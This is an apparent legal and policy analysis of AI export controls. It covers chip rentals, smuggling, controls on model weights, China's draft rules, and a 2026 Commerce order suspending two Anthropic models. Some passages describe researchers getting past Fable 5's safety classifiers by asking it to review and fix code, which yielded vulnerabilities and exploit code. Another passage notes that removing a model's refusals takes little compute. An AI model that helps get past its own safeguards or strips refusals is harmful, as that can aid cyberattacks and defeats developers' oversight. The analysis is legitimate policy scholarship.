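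BIS says it wants to keep this computing power from being used for the "training or running of advanced SI models". The threshold is much better suited to limiting training than to limiting running. If 760 H100s reached only 10% of their peak speed while running the same 40-billion-parameter model, they would still produce about 940,000 tokens a second, or 81 billion a day. At 20,000 tokens per person per day, that would serve about four million people. The cyber-espionage and weapons research that BIS gives as reasons for the rule might need only a small fraction of that. A company can also run more copies of a model by spreading them over unlinked data centers, with little loss.

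The table also shows a tension in US policy. BIS now requires a license to rent 800 chips to Alibaba in Malaysia because of what a Chinese company might do with them, but it had already approved the sale of 75,000 to Alibaba in China. BIS reviewed the sale, while nobody in government had to review the rentals, and one could defend the policy for that reason. But a review protects national security only if officials refuse the dangerous cases, and a buyer with 75,000 H200s could train a very large model in under six weeks.

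### Megaspeed and the evidence on smuggling

The Singaporean company Megaspeed rents computing power to Chinese companies from data centers in Southeast Asia. The US government suspects it of also diverting restricted Nvidia chips to China. Its former chief executive, Alice Huang, reportedly helped arrange $12 billion in deals with Nvidia. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to her.

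A chip and its share of a server cost very roughly $40,000, so $12 billion would buy about 300,000 chips. Nobody has shown how many of them, if any, went to China. Megaspeed could have provided much of what its customers wanted without moving any chips there, because a company in Shanghai could rent a chip in Malaysia and train a model on it almost as easily as on one nearby.

According to a chronology published by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026), Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 after its own monitoring found suspicious activity, and it asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean officials inspected the company and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over. Commerce paused its own inquiry at Justice's request, and no charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia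 had been reported by November 11, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026).

The inspection shows that the physical advantages of chips are real. American agents could travel to a company on the other side of the world and question the person in charge alongside local police. But they did so only after Megaspeed had bought its chips, and the investigation had been open for at least nearly two years when those November reports appeared. Singapore has also investigated possible false declarations about servers that passed through on their way to Malaysia.

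More investigators might not have made the government act sooner. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held off to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China, and said he understood both sides. Democrats on two House committees have asked Lutnick whether anyone halted the inquiry. If Trump's explanation is right, an export control agency can find a suspected violator and still delay action because its superiors want to avoid conflict with the country the controls target.

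The two departments report that, under the current administration, prosecutors have charged 17 defendants in six investigations with smuggling billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors. At my rough estimate of $40,000 a chip, each billion dollars would buy about 25,000 chips. If most of the goods were AI hardware, the charges would involve at least 50,000 chips, which may well be more than the number of H200s that reached China lawfully. The charges are allegations, and they cover only the smuggling that investigators found, so the true total could be much larger.

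The departments also say that penalties across export control cases have risen eighteenfold since the Biden administration. That figure measures money, so a few big cases can account for most of it. The earlier penalty against Applied Materials alone was over $252 million. The share of diverted chips that investigators find would be a better measure of enforcement, but they can't calculate it without knowing how many they missed.

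Even so, smuggling 50,000 chips through intermediaries is slower, riskier and more expensive than ordering them. The large training run in the earlier example needed 100,000 chips in one place for five weeks, which a smuggler delivering a few thousand at a time to different buyers does not supply. The 879,000 chips that BIS approved for sale would be enough for almost nine clusters of that size. At these volumes, the gap in computing power between American and Chinese companies depends more on what BIS licenses, and on whether the sales go through, than on the smuggling that prosecutors have charged. Senators recently cited estimates of six to nine months for the gap in what the models can do, which reflects much besides chips.

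### Chips that report their location

BIS usually learns that a chip has moved by sending someone to look for it. Some proposals would have the chip itself provide the evidence. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. Since no signal travels faster than light, the time this takes sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

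maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time / 2

If a server in Singapore gets a correct reply from a chip within 10 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometers away. The southern coast of the Chinese island of Hainan is almost 2,000 kilometers from Singapore, so the chip can't be there or in mainland China. Network delays can make a chip look farther away than it is, but never closer, so a slow reply doesn't prove that anyone has moved the chip. The operator would need a chance to explain the delay.

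The method depends on the secret key staying inside the chip, since anyone who extracted it could send the chip's replies from somewhere else. It also works best for chips built to support it, so it might not cover the many already in use. Foreign buyers may dislike hardware that reports to an American agency. But BIS could check thousands of chips in a day and send its agents where the replies look wrong.

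No law yet requires the Commerce Department to track AI chips. In mid-November 2026, Senate bills included a proposal for the department to do so, to keep chips from being diverted to unauthorized places, according to ABC News. Another proposal would let Congress review licenses to sell advanced AI chips to China. The House has passed a separate bill to extend export controls to remote access.

Location checks would help most against smuggling, which the government suspects Megaspeed of, but they would not help at all against its rental business. A chip in Malaysia that a Chinese company rents would pass every check because it is where it should be. To enforce § 744.24, BIS needs to know who the customers are and who owns them, and it will have to learn this from contracts, payments and the data centers' records.

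### Control over holders and over systems

Chip controls give the US government partial control over who can train the largest models. They are most effective when a developer needs tens of thousands of chips together, and much less so when it needs only a few hundred to run an existing model. They are therefore better at delaying new capabilities than at limiting the use of existing ones. The length of the delay depends as much on political choices, such as the H200 approvals, as on enforcement.

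Export controls on chips do nothing directly to keep an AI system under human control. In Malaysia, a local company would need a license for chips to train a cautious model, while an American company could get the same chips to train a reckless one by filing only a report. The rule makes sense if the danger is that chips end up in China, but officials can learn very little from the location of a company's headquarters about whether its models will accept correction.

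Chip records could still be useful to an authority that wanted to examine models. A developer can hide its plans more easily than a building full of servers, so a government that knows where the large clusters are also knows roughly who could attempt a very large training run. BIS could make safety testing a condition of a chip license for a foreign data center, much as it already asks Chinese buyers to show adequate security. But an American developer that buys its chips and trains its models at home never applies for such a license, so BIS couldn't impose the condition on it.

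## Model weights as a controlled export

An American developer that trains its models at home never has to apply for a chip license, but it may want to send a finished model abroad to run it closer to customers or sell a copy. From January 2025 to November 2026, the US control list had an entry, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of the most advanced models. The entry was part of a rule that, according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*, would have imposed the first export controls on model weights. BIS never enforced the entry and has now deleted it, but a government that wants to restrict weights again will probably start from its text.

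### Why weights fit export law

An export license permits a particular transfer, so export controls work best when there is a definite item, sender and recipient. Model weights fit that description better than anything else an AI developer makes. They are stored in a file, the developer knows which machines hold it, and copying it to a foreign server happens at a definite time. A control list can also describe the file by the amount of compute used in training. By contrast, an engineer's knowledge of how to train a model is much harder to separate from the engineer, and a model's answers are sent out in millions of small transfers.

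BIS also had a strategic reason to choose weights. A rival that knows a model's design still can't use the model without its weights, and training comparable weights takes thousands of advanced chips. Chip controls already make that training hard, and weight controls also make it hard for the rival to get a finished model instead.

Export controls on model weights are much easier to define in law than to enforce. At two bytes per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up 2 terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive and can be sent over a 10-gigabit connection in about 27 minutes without passing a customs officer. BIS treated this as a reason to be strict. A terrorist group that obtained the weights once could have the model's full capabilities permanently, and nobody could easily stop further copies.

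### What entry 4E091 covered

The entry applied to the "parameters" of any model trained with 10^26 or more operations. Parameters meant every value learned in training. The operation count included the initial training run, fine-tuning and other later training, but not data collection.

BIS set the threshold there because weaker models were already stored all over the world and available from foreign developers, so controlling them would have achieved little. Government experts also expected the next generation of models to make it significantly easier to threaten national security. Compute is only a rough measure of what a model can do, and BIS said it would consider better ones as they appeared.

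A developer could have tried to stay under the threshold by having a large model write the training data for a smaller one, which is a form of distillation. The entry mostly prevented this. If more than 10% of the training operations used unpublished data from a single model, the developer had to add the operations used to generate that data. If that model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations used to train it as well. Suppose a company spent 3 × 10^25 operations training a small model, a third of them on text written by its own closed model, which had taken 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train. The small model would have counted as at least 1.5 × 10^26, well over the threshold. A company that distilled a competitor's closed model would have struggled to calculate its total, because it wouldn't know how many operations the competitor had used.

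Models trained abroad could also fall under the entry. BIS extended its existing controls on foreign goods made with American technology by treating a training cluster as the factory and the weights as its product. A French company that trained a model above the compute threshold in Paris on Nvidia chips would have had to follow American rules before sending the weights to Brazil. Training the model a little more on chips outside US control would not have exempted it.

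### Published models and models built from them

The entry did not cover published weights. In January 2025 BIS knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it judged the best open models less powerful than the best closed ones. It concluded that, "for now", the benefits of open publication outweighed the risks. Small research groups could use open weights to study safety and defenses against cyberattacks, small companies could build specialized products such as translation tools, and governments could assess the models for themselves. Part of this reasoning depended on open models remaining less powerful than closed ones, so it would weaken as they caught up.

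The entry also exempted any closed model trained with less compute than a developer would need to match the most capable published model. If matching that model would take 3 × 10^26 operations, every closed model trained with fewer operations than that was exempt. BIS reasoned that nobody has an incentive to divert a model weaker than one they can download. But this meant that a developer anywhere, including in China, could loosen the American control by publishing a more capable model.

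The exemption extended to private models built from open ones. A company could train published weights further and keep the result private without coming under the entry, as long as the extra training stayed within 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the original training, whichever was higher. (BIS's introduction to the rule gives the first figure as 2 × 10^25, but the entry was the binding text.) For an open model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, the limit would have been 5 × 10^25. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less. Training the earlier 40-billion-parameter model on another 10 billion tokens took 2.4 × 10^21 operations, about a twenty-thousandth of that limit. Removing a model's refusals usually takes even less, so a company could have done it and exported the result freely.

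### Four transfers

The rule required a license to export the weights of a closed model above the threshold to any country, so an American developer would have needed one to copy its model to a data center in Germany unless an exception applied. One exception covered recipients headquartered in the United States or in 18 other places: 12 countries in western and northern Europe, plus Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and Taiwan. The list left out some American allies, including the NATO members Poland, Portugal and Greece.

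If the developer wanted to send the same model to India, which was also off the list, the outcome depended on who would receive it there. The recipient's headquarters mattered more than the location of the servers:

| Recipient | Servers in Germany | Servers in India | Servers in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer itself, or a company from a favored place | License exception | License exception | License needed |
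| An Indian company | License needed, presumption of denial | License needed, presumption of denial | License needed, presumption of denial |

The developer could therefore have put the weights on its own servers in Mumbai without applying for a license. To give them to an Indian company in Frankfurt, it would have needed a license, which BIS was likely to refuse.

The exception came with security conditions, which companies had to meet by January 2026. The data center had to meet the US government's standard for cloud services that hold its most sensitive unclassified data, and an outside assessor had to confirm this every year. The server rooms could not have windows. The site needed either guards on patrol at all hours or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response. Nobody who had worked for the government, military or intelligence service of an arms-embargoed country could have unescorted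 access.

Other conditions protected the file itself. The weights had to sit on machines that no other organization used, and the operator had to limit how fast data could leave through every connection. If a connection was fast enough to leak the weights within six months, the operator could use it only for a narrow service, such as answering prompts. For a 2-terabyte file, the threshold is about 127 kilobytes a second, which is slower than most home internet. The rule did not require any of these serious precautions against theft from a developer that kept its only copy in Texas, because that developer exported nothing.

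The third transfer, an open release, needed no license. The developer would have needed BIS's approval to send the file to one company in India, but it could publish the file for everyone, including that company and the Chinese military. BIS stated that its security guidelines did not prevent intentional publication. Licensing further copies of a file is pointless once it is public, but that doesn't explain why the first upload should need no license. The rule based that exemption on BIS's judgment about the benefits of openness.

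In the fourth case, a Chinese citizen who works for the developer in California opens the weights file. BIS had listed weights as technology (the E in 4E091), so this would normally be a deemed export. But the rule exempted permanent regular employees of any nationality at companies headquartered in the United States or a favored place. The employee could open the file without a license, though sending a copy to Shanghai would have been an ordinary export. A researcher visiting from a Chinese university for a month would probably have needed a license to see the same file.

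The rule did not restrict remote use, so the Indian company that could not get a copy of the weights could still pay to send the model prompts. BIS presented this as a strength of the policy, because people everywhere could benefit from the best models while the weights stayed in secure places. BIS also hoped that a slower spread would leave time to understand the risks of each generation of models and develop safety measures. The rule did not require developers to use the time that way, or exporters to show that their models would accept correction.

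### How the rule ended

The rule took effect on January 13, 2025, but companies had until May 15 to comply. On May 13 the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule and had told its staff not to enforce it. Many people date the rule's end to that announcement. Akin Gump's headline, *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*, does so too, although the text beneath it correctly describes an instruction not to enforce the rule. The department published two versions of the announcement, one saying it had "announced" a rescission and the other that it had "initiated" one.

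An agency can't repeal a regulation just by issuing a press release. *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (Chemical Facility Security News, 2026) reports that BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review on February 26, 2026, and withdrew it about two weeks later. That rule was meant to rescind parts of the 2025 framework. In May, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, answered a question from Senator Elizabeth Warren about the 2025 rule's legal status. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) concludes that the 2025 rule was still legally in effect, and that the policy of not enforcing it was itself a rule that the department should have submitted to Congress.

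BIS formally removed the rule on November 19, 2026, in the same document that restricted the rental of chips. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS removed most of the 2025 rule, including 4E091, but kept an exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of the controls on foreign-made chips. The entry for weights had been in the regulations for just over 22 months. For the last 18 months of that period, a developer that sent covered weights to an Indian company without a license would have been breaking a rule that BIS had promised not to enforce.

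### The law that still reaches weights

Closed weights are still subject to the export regulations after the entry's deletion because they are unpublished technology or software. Without an entry of their own, most probably belong in the catch-all class, EAR99. Some could fall under another entry. For example, BIS might treat a model's weights as missile technology if a company trained the model on controlled missile designs and it could reproduce them.

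A developer can send an EAR99 item to most countries without a license. It still needs one for embargoed countries such as Iran and North Korea, for many companies on BIS's restricted lists, and for prohibited uses such as developing nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. BIS can also single out a developer, as it did with Anthropic in June 2026.

This leaves a large gap. A data center in Malaysia needs a license to rent 800 H100 chips to a Chinese company. An American developer could apparently sell the same company a copy of its best closed model without a license, if no other entry covers the weights, the buyer is on no restricted list and BIS has not singled out the developer. Developers refrain because the weights are their most valuable property and BIS would surely intervene. Foreign developers have even more freedom, because the provision on foreign-made weights applied only to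 items in 4E091 and now covers nothing.

### The encryption precedent

The American exemption for published material is much older than AI, and its hardest test came from encryption. Until 1996 the State Department licensed most strong encryption software as a munition. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free email encryption program called PGP, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years, then dropped the case without charges.

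US export controls on encryption led to some absurd distinctions. The State Department let the engineer Philip Karn export a textbook with encryption code printed in it, but not a disk containing the same code. Supporters of the encryption program PGP later printed its source code as a book, shipped the book to Europe and scanned it into a computer.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued in 1995 over having to get a license to publish an encryption program. The trial judge ruled in 1996 that source code is speech. In 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court in San Francisco held, two to one, that the licensing rules were a prior restraint, meaning that people had to get official permission before they could speak. The panel objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion and that applicants had no firm deadline for a decision and no access to the courts. The full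 court agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the opinion, so it never became binding. In 2000, in a case brought by the law professor Peter Junger, another appeals court held that the Constitution protects source code and that judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it.

By then the government had largely given up restricting the publication of encryption source code. In January 2000 it began letting anyone post such code online after emailing officials the web address, and it has since dropped the email requirement for code that uses standard encryption methods.

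The cases don't rule out requiring a license to publish weights. The judges relied on the fact that people write source code partly for other people to read, but nobody writes weights or can read them in the ordinary sense. Since 2020, BIS regulations have also restricted files posted online that a machine can use directly to produce a gun. Weights that a computer can load and run seem closer to such a file than to a page of code. A court might still protect a researcher who publishes weights for others to study. If it did, the objections in Bernstein's case suggest that a licensing law would be more likely to survive with clear standards, deadlines and a right to go to court.

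Encryption was also harder to keep from foreigners. The mathematics was public, so a good programmer abroad could write an equivalent program in weeks. Training an equivalent of a frontier model takes months and tens of thousands of chips, so a license requirement is more useful for closed weights than it was for encryption. Once published, model weights are like published encryption software, because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied.

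### China's draft controls

On October 16, 2026, China proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to its list of prohibited and restricted exports. The current list, the Chinese Ministry of Commerce's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), has one part for prohibited technologies and a much longer part for restricted ones. The draft would prohibit the export of 14 of the new technologies and restrict the other 26, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The prohibited technologies would include the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve national defense, core government work or critical information infrastructure.

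These definitions depend on a model's training data and users, whereas 4E091 depended on compute, so a small model could fall under the ban while a much larger one did not. A Chinese official can ask a developer what data it used, but a foreign buyer would have trouble checking this.

The draft would cover running a model on overseas servers if the model contains restricted technology. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that Chinese companies operating their own computing centers abroad would get simplified licensing. Like the American exception, this would ease the rules for companies that keep control of the model. The commerce ministry says most AI technology would remain freely exportable, and that the controls are partly meant to prevent misuse, such as AI that writes and modifies malicious software on its own.

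The Chinese draft differs most from the American rule on open releases. It would not control technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers. But the ministry offers open-source exports only simplified licensing, which implies that a developer would need permission before first publishing a model containing restricted technology. Under 4E091, an American developer could publish any model without permission.

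Exporters have had to register certain overseas transfers since the day the draft came out, while they wait for final rules. Within a week, the developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the process for releasing models openly and licensing them for use abroad. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026), by the staff of ChinaTechNews, attributes this report to an account affiliated with state media and calls the result an approval. A registration works as a license if officials can refuse to complete it.

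Like the American rule, the draft exempts remote use through websites, apps and programming interfaces, even when the underlying model is restricted. AsiaOne cites a July Reuters report that Chinese officials had considered going further and had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and other companies whether to restrict overseas access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones.

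## Remote use as an export: the June 2026 order against Anthropic

Both the American entry for model weights and the Chinese draft left people free to use a restricted model over the internet. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department instead treated remote use of two of Anthropic's models as an export. It ordered the company to get a license before letting any foreign national use them. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its customers were foreign, so it shut the models off for everyone. Commerce withdrew the order 18 days later, before any court had ruled on it.

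### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They share one underlying model, which Anthropic says can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled experts. Anthropic limited Mythos 5 to a small group of organizations it trusted to use the model for defending computer systems, and sold Fable 5 to the public with much stronger safeguards.

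Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes those safeguards. The company trained the model to decline dangerous requests and added classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block anything that looks like help with a cyberattack. Because classifiers make mistakes, Anthropic set them to block many requests that were probably harmless too, so that someone who gets only slightly past them should get help with nothing worse than those requests.

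Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, soon found a way past the safeguards. Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly alerted the White House.

The two sides disagree about what happened next. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. An official quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* said the company claimed its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was unreachable at a wellness retreat. A source close to Anthropic denied that there was a retreat. The source said that the first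 call contained no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, and that Anthropic never refused to fix anything. These accounts are partly compatible, since a company might decline to withdraw its main product within 90 minutes but still be willing to fix it.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a license before any export or transfer of either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a repost of a Bloomberg report. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

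In export law, a foreign person is roughly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. A Canadian engineer in San Francisco on a work visa is a foreign person, but would not be with a green card. A user's internet address does not show their citizenship or immigration status. Many people also used Fable 5 through other companies' products, so Anthropic may never have known their names. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic disabled both models that night.

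The users who lost access included US allies. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, was evaluating the two models at the time, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

### How the order ended

Anthropic and the government held talks every day. On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, that ended the license requirement for sharing Mythos 5 with the organizations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. The list included more than 100 US companies and agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Lutnick could change the list at any time. Fable 5 stayed under the original order.

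On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls, and Anthropic restored access the next day. The withdrawal letter lists three commitments by the company: to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) notes that Commerce reserved the right to bring the license requirement back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The letter has no criteria for doing so and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. (The law firm had represented a company that sued over the order.)

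Lutnick ended the dispute by removing the license requirement instead of granting a license for general access. Anthropic therefore restored access to its models through negotiation, and nobody outside the talks can tell what would have been enough to get a license.

Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it interrupts ordinary coding work more often than before. When it blocks a request, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead.

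### How dangerous was the bypass?

The government has never published its evidence. Sacks said the bypass allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon". Officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. If so, anyone with a Fable 5 account could have used something close to Mythos 5, which Anthropic had kept from the public.

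According to Anthropic, the technique consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and the vulnerabilities it found were minor and already known. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argues that nearly all releases would stop if the whole industry had to withdraw models over such findings. The company later gave the same tasks to other models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of an attack.

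These tests are good evidence that the reported examples were unremarkable. They are weaker evidence of what the technique could have done for a skilled attacker with a harder target, because a task that every model can do doesn't show whether a bypass is weak or strong. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos 5, but it had an obvious commercial interest in that conclusion. The conclusion has some outside support, including a letter from more than 80 cybersecurity executives that called the threat overstated. By Anthropic's account, the Commerce Department's own testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". The public evidence favors Anthropic, though officials may have had evidence that they kept secret.

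The new classifier is an odd fix if the danger was as grave as Sacks said. According to Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8 could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration, so a user the classifier blocks may get similar help from that older model.

Hoefer distinguishes between restricting a model only if it adds to what an adversary can already get elsewhere and restricting any model with a sensitive capability. Hoefer takes the broader standard seriously because nobody can take a capability back once it has spread. It is also easier to apply, since officials don't have to know what every other model can do. But the order fits neither standard well. The narrower standard required evidence that the bypass gave adversaries something they couldn't get elsewhere. The broader one should also have led officials to restrict GPT-5.5, which the government reportedly had no plans to do.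 Some commentators suspected that the administration had singled Anthropic out because of the Pentagon dispute.

The inclusion of Mythos 5 is also hard to explain. The reported bypass got around Fable 5's safeguards, which is little evidence of whether the vetted partners using Mythos 5 were trustworthy. As another possible motive, Hoefer mentions a report that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and that officials feared the group would copy the model's abilities. The report had a single source, and Anthropic says the government never raised the issue. But Semafor also reported US concern that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too close to China, apparently including a South Korean telecommunications company. These concerns would explain the restriction on Mythos 5 better than Amazon's findings do.

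Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, are drafting a common scale for bypasses. It would score how much a bypass adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to discover. Based on Anthropic's own tests, the Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion. The scale is meant to guide developers' responses, so a government that adopted it would still have to decide what score justifies taking a model away from its users.

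### The letter's legal grounds

Lutnick's order was an "is informed" letter, so it needed no public rulemaking. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular parties in China, often before publishing a broader rule. Secrecy and speed are useful in those cases because a public proposal would give the buyer months to stock up. The Anthropic letter, by contrast, covered every foreigner in the world.

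Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter:

- **50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1)**, part of the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
- **§ 744.22(b)** of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) lets BIS require a license for specific exports if there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military-intelligence users or uses in certain countries, including China and Russia.

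Although either one could justify requiring a license for an export, it would not establish that a person who types a question into Claude has received an export. The order is lawful as applied to ordinary users only if the model is an item covered by the regulations and letting someone use it counts as exporting or releasing it.

### Is a model an item under the EAR?

The weights are almost certainly subject to the EAR, since Anthropic has never published them. An is-informed letter can cover any item subject to the EAR, so Lutnick did not need 4E091, the entry for model weights, which BIS was not enforcing.

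But the letter restricted the "Model" and did not mention weights. Mayer Brown calls this the first time Commerce has treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. Export law defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use something, but the letter doesn't identify what the models would help people make or use. In the government's defense, Loveless argues in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and that a frontier model is exactly the kind of dual-use capability they exist to control. A court would probably accept this much, because a running model is largely a file that the law already covers.

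Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggests that Anthropic might rely on the regulations' exemption for software that its owner has made widely available. This defense looks weak because, although hundreds of millions of people could send prompts to Fable 5, Anthropic gave none of them the software. The company could hardly claim to have distributed the model to the public while also arguing that its users never received it.

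### Is answering a prompt a release?

Barring foreigners inside the United States depended on the deemed-export rule, which applies only if someone releases controlled technology or source code to them. Under the regulations, a release can be a conversation or document that conveys the technology, or an inspection that reveals it. BIS explained in 2016 that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that theoretical or potential access is not one. A Fable 5 user sees an answer on a screen, which doesn't reveal the weights, architecture or code that stay on the server.

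BIS had also given advice on remote computing three times. In 2009 a company asked whether cloud computing was subject to the EAR, and whether a provider had to find out its customers' nationality. BIS concluded that providing computing power was not subject to the regulations, because the provider sent the user no controlled goods, software or technology. On that reasoning, a provider had no export rule to enforce against foreign users. According to Burns (2013), BIS found in 2011 that there was no deemed export when foreign technicians ran a cloud service, because the provider was not an exporter. In 2014 another company asked whether the 2009 advice applied to an online store where customers use software in the cloud without downloading it. BIS reaffirmed its position, although Morgan Lewis (2014) warned that some common practices of cloud providers could still bring them under the rules.

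The 2014 case closely resembles that of Fable 5, whose customers also use every feature of a program they never receive. All three opinions were still on the BIS website when Lutnick sent the letter.

The treatment of object code supports the same conclusion. Programmers write source code, which software turns into object code that computers can run but people can barely read. The rule on deemed exports covers source code but not object code, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from the object code. An American company can therefore give a foreign employee a finished program without making a deemed export. Harvard Law Review argues that if the possibility of laborious reverse engineering doesn't make sharing a program a release, the possibility of copying a model through its answers shouldn't make remote use of the model a release.

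The government's best argument on this point would be that remote access could let a rival gradually extract the technology through distillation, or training its own models on Claude's answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. But distillation needs answers in bulk, so the argument supports controls on laboratories that might copy the model, and perhaps limits on how much one customer can ask. It gives little reason to block a foreign customer who asks a few everyday questions.

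The order therefore had a much stronger basis for some transfers than for others:

| Transfer to a foreign person | What the person receives | Basis in export law |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic copies the weights to a server abroad | The file | Strong |
| A foreign employee in California opens the weights | The file's contents | Fairly strong, if weights count as technology and not object code |
| A customer abroad sends prompts to a US server | Answers | Weak, given BIS's own opinions |
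| A foreign customer in the United States sends prompts | Answers | Weak, since a deemed export requires a release |

Advisory opinions don't bind an agency forever, and BIS could argue that its old advice concerned ordinary software. Reddie (2026) writes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that what crosses the border is "access to capability rather than possession of technology". A spy who needs one working attack may get as much from the model's answer as from a copy of the model. That is a good reason for Congress or BIS to change the rules, but it doesn't show that the existing rules already treated access as an export.

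### Could the answers themselves be controlled technology?

Rozenshtein, a law professor and former Justice Department adviser, proposes a theory that avoids the problem of release. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. If equipment or software for cyberattacks is such an item, an answer explaining how to build or use it might be controlled technology too, and Anthropic plainly sends its answers to users. The model would then be like an engineer who may talk to foreigners about most things but needs a license to discuss missile guidance.

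This is the government's most promising theory because it addresses what officials said they feared, but it covers only a small share of the answers. The regulations exclude published information, so an answer that repeats a public report about a known flaw would not count. Since 2022 the control list has covered technology for developing certain intrusion software, but it exempts information shared with those responsible for fixing a vulnerability. Much of the help with finding and repairing flaws that Anthropic says the bypass produced could fall within that exemption, while new attack code written for a foreign intelligence service would not.

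The letter also did not rely on this theory. It named the two models and required a license for all access to them, without listing any dangerous outputs or the controlled items those outputs would help someone make. Rozenshtein accepts that Commerce would have to defend a ban on all access as a precaution, arguing that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably stop the controlled answers. The case would then depend on how well the classifiers worked, which the two sides disputed. BIS's view that potential access is not a release would be another obstacle, because most foreign users would never have asked for or received a dangerous answer.

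### From military intelligence to every foreigner

Even if remote use is an export, § 744.22 concerns military-intelligence users and uses in a limited set of countries, and Canada is not one of them. The government answers that access can be diverted, since a Russian intelligence officer can open an account through a front company in Toronto and Anthropic can't tell who is behind it. Lutnick used this language in his later letters, explaining the relaxation by the "diversion risks" that the models now presented. Mayer Brown agrees that the models' reported hacking abilities give some factual basis for a concern about foreign military intelligence.

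But diversion is a risk with nearly everything the United States exports, and BIS normally responds by restricting particular buyers, uses or countries. The provision refers to specific exports. If an unacceptable risk of diversion could justify a worldwide ban on any product that people can resell or share, the list of countries would hardly matter. Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for using the provision this way.

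The EAR also prohibit Americans from knowingly supporting military-intelligence services in those countries, even when the support involves no export or transfer of technology. BIS could have used that rule to warn Anthropic against serving accounts connected to Chinese or Russian intelligence. The rule fits remote use better than § 744.22 does, but it would have left almost every foreign customer unaffected.

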